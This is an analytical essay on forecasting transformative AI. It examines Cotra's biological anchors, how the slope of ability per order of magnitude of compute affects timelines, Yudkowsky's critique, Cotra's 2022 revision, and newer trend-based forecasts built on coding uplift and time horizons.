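Cotra's calculation doesn't include a slope. Each anchor gives one amount of compute at which AI becomes transformative, but doesn't specify how good a model would be with a tenth as much. The slope affects how long a system that falls short of the target would take to reach it. If a system is 3 SDs short and effective compute grows by one OOM a year, the wait is three years at a slope of 1 SD per OOM and nine months at a slope of 4.

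If the slope is shallow, the date depends heavily on how demanding the target is. The median professional and the best one in a profession of two million are about 5 SDs apart, so AI would match them five years apart at a slope of 1, but only 15 months apart at a slope of 4. People with quite different definitions of AGI should therefore give similar dates if the slope is steep, and most of their disagreement will be about how much compute it takes to reach human level. Forecasters who put this at $10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$ FLOP will differ by two years at either slope.

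In 2020 the location was by far the larger uncertainty. The medians of the anchors span 13 OOMs, while the human range, at 7 SDs, covers 7 OOMs at a slope of 1 and less than 2 at a slope of 4. Leaving out the slope was therefore a reasonable simplification. Evaluators can now give AI systems and professionals the same tasks and see roughly where the systems stand. The location is therefore less uncertain, so the choice of target matters more and leaving out the slope is less reasonable.

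### How much weight the anchors deserve

A steep slope would make forecasts of compute more useful for predicting ability. It should also make the anchors that require less compute more plausible. Cotra doesn't make this argument, but it follows from Cotra's reasons for doubting those anchors.

The main problem with the lifetime anchor was that nobody had already built transformative AI. Even after Cotra's upward adjustment, the anchor implied a substantial chance that training such a system would take less compute than training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. It also implied a large chance that the training would cost $30 million to $1 billion, which many companies could have afforded. If the anchor were right, the yearly value of AI would soon jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, whereas most technologies improve more continuously.

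How strongly the lack of valuable AI in 2020 counts against low compute requirements depends on the slope. Suppose the median person's level lay at $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, two OOMs above GPT-3. At a slope of 1 SD per OOM, GPT-3 would have been 2 SDs below the median person and able to do a lot of simple paid work. It couldn't do that work, which would count heavily against such a low requirement. At a slope of 4, GPT-3 would have been 8 SDs below the median, and nobody would expect useful work from it. The lack of valuable AI would then be weak evidence about what two more OOMs could do.

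When the slope is steep, it also takes less extra compute to make up for a worse design. If a model with as much compute as a human brain is 4 SDs weaker than a person because evolution produced a better design, closing the gap takes four OOMs of extra compute at a slope of 1 SD per OOM and one OOM at a slope of 4.

Cotra's doubts about the genome anchor depend less on the slope. A network with as few parameters as the anchor assumes would have to use each one millions of times per step, instead of the usual 1 to 100 times, and nobody knew how to design one. Cotra calculated that if designing such networks were easy, about $2 million would have paid for a mouse-sized one that could learn new video games as well as a person. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn like this.

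Yudkowsky, by contrast, rejected the whole method. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains that he distrusted the anchors and also expected a paradigm change that would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but people could in 1920, and "a gain in efficiency" would be a poor description of that change.

*Bio Anchors*, an archive of passages from the debate, includes an example about Go. If better algorithms save as little compute as Cotra assumed, a program built with 2006 methods could have played at a professional level using 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish a way to train networks with many layers. On the historical trend in Go, 16 times the compute adds only about 300 Elo, half the gain from one change to the design of AlphaGo's network.

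Yudkowsky didn't put his point in terms of slopes, but it suggests that compute-based forecasts deserve less weight if the easy gains near human level come from small changes in method, because compute then predicts capability less well. Progress would depend more on new ideas, which forecasters can't count in advance as they can data centres under construction.

Both effects can be real at once, since effective compute includes better methods. A trend line can include those methods, however large their contribution, if they improve steadily. But if most of the gain comes from a few discoveries, effective compute will jump whenever someone makes one, and a forecaster can't get a date by extending the trend.

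So far, the record favours steady improvement. Astral Codex Ten finds no change of paradigm by early 2026 and only one visible change in the trend since 2020. That came around 2024, when models began reasoning at run time and the length of tasks they could complete started to grow faster. Yudkowsky was right, however, that 2050 was too late. He argued that if the existing paradigm wasn't going to pay off until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first, but the existing paradigm paid off early. He gave few dates, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

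The case for giving more weight to anchors with low compute requirements is fairly weak, because it needs a steep slope and evidence from language models mostly suggests a slope of around 1.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after the original forecast, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that Cotra lowered the bar for what AI would have to do. Cotra had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, particularly scientific research, but by 2022 thought that automating most of AI research would be enough. Suppose that when AI developers arrive, people working alone would still need ten years to build an AI scientist. If the AI developers make the field ten times as fast, that work takes one year, so the world changes soon after the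 easier goal is met.

A lower capability threshold brings the forecast date forward by more when the slope is shallow. If automating AI research takes 2 SDs less ability than automating all of science (an invented figure), then at a slope of 1 SD per OOM it needs 2 OOMs less compute and arrives five years earlier, at Cotra's 0.4 OOMs a year. At a slope of 4, it arrives 15 months earlier.

Cotra also gave more weight to short training tasks. The original forecast allowed for long horizons mainly because a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and each practice attempt could take hours or more. A model that automates AI research can work on tasks similar to those in its training data. Programming suits this well because there is a huge amount of code to train on and a computer can quickly check whether a program works.

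For similar reasons, Cotra added an anchor for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. The short-horizon anchor had averaged about 32 seconds, so the shorter horizon lowers the compute requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude. A dollar in 2020 also bought nearly ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated, which narrows the gap between required and affordable compute by about another order of magnitude.

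Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, by contrast, pushed Cotra's forecast later. It implies that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, which is faster than Cotra had assumed, so a brain-sized model would need more data. A reader found it strange that learning to train models with less compute should have this effect. The forecast moved later because Cotra sets the model's size by comparison with the brain. Fixing the level of performance instead would have moved the date closer. This is a weakness of the anchors, since developers care about performance and have no reason to match the size of a brain.

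Readers also noticed that Cotra's new probability rose by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that the boom in spending couldn't last. If it didn't produce transformative AI, compute would grow more slowly afterwards, and the probability would rise more slowly too. Another reader thought nobody could know the boom would end so close to 2040, and that allowing for that uncertainty would make the slowdown more gradual.

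### What the forecast got right and wrong

The largest error was Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. According to Astral Codex Ten, which uses Epoch AI's data, the true figure was about 200%, so efficiency roughly tripled every year.

Cotra's number came mainly from one study of image recognition. In 2019, matching AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had originally. The compute needed had therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. Later research suggested raising the rate instead, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and efficiency was rising much faster on hard tasks. But even the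 unadjusted 68% would have removed less than a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra had warned that the rate of efficiency gains was the least researched part of the forecast.

Spending and hardware prices were close to the forecast, but Cotra didn't allow for longer training runs. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The table shows when effective compute would reach the median of each anchor at each rate, starting from GPT-3 in mid-2020.

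| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold a year | Year reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

These dates assume constant growth. Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025, which is why the original median was later than most dates in the table's middle column. Faster growth brings the medium-horizon date forward by nine years and narrows the gap between the short- and long-horizon dates from nine years to five. Raising the target by 2 SDs at a slope of 1.2 adds three years at the slower growth rate but only about a year and a half at the faster one.

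If the faster rate is right, AI passed the lifetime anchor's median in 2024 without becoming transformative, which is some evidence against the anchor. Kaplan's account suggests that algorithms contributed an even larger share of the growth at Anthropic.

The higher rate also gives a much more believable figure for the Go example. If efficiency tripled every year for a decade, playing professional Go with the methods of 2006 would take about 59,000 times as much compute as with the methods of 2016. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore partly to Cotra's number and only partly to the idea of converting methods into compute.

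Astral Codex Ten's assessment of the anchors themselves is fairly generous. AI systems have already mastered most tasks that take people seconds, and most useful projects can be split into parts that take less than a year, so the shortest and longest horizons now both look wrong. But they were wrong in opposite directions, so a forecast that kept only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would give nearly the same dates. The essay leaves open whether this was good design or luck.

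When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, its forecast for AGI moved to 2030. This is encouraging for the method, but AGI hasn't arrived, so the review can only compare the old forecast with newer ones. If the newer forecasts are wrong, Cotra's dates might look better again.

Some critics noticed this weakness early. nostalgebraist argued that the forecast really depended on one or two inputs. His main example was Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, but he also doubted the estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

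The method's flexibility is also a problem. One forecaster recalled entering different values in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked what the anchors added if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's intuitions. The forecaster answered that working through the inputs had changed those intuitions. That is a fair defence of using the spreadsheet to think through timelines, but a weaker defence of any date it produces.

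### Measured trends instead of brains

Newer forecasts rely much less on biology. The AI Futures Model still uses effective compute but estimates the amount required from the performance of existing AI systems, which its developers consider better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

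The original version extrapolated METR's time horizons until they seemed long enough for this milestone. With three months of new data, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). But nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) therefore added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which they prefer. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

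In their simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now $u_0$, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $u_1$, and the doubling time is $d$ months, then

$$\text{wait in months} = d \times \log_2 \frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These imply a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters more, since a value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would make the wait almost four years.

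Extrapolating a trend like this doesn't require knowing the slope, because yearly progress in ability already includes it. If an AI system gains 1.2 SDs a year and has 3 SDs to go, it will take two and a half years, whether compute grows quickly and each OOM adds a little ability or compute grows slowly and each OOM adds a lot. If growth in effective compute halves, the wait doubles in both cases. But the forecaster must assume that the slope stays the same over the remaining distance. A forecast based on a measured trend is as vulnerable to a plateau or a sudden gain just ahead as one based on brains.

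Help from AI can also speed up the growth of effective compute, and this has recently moved forecasts the most. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

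Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt the errors would change the main conclusion. METR's estimate is the larger source of uncertainty, because METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A speed-up of 1.3 would support a date in 2027 much less strongly.
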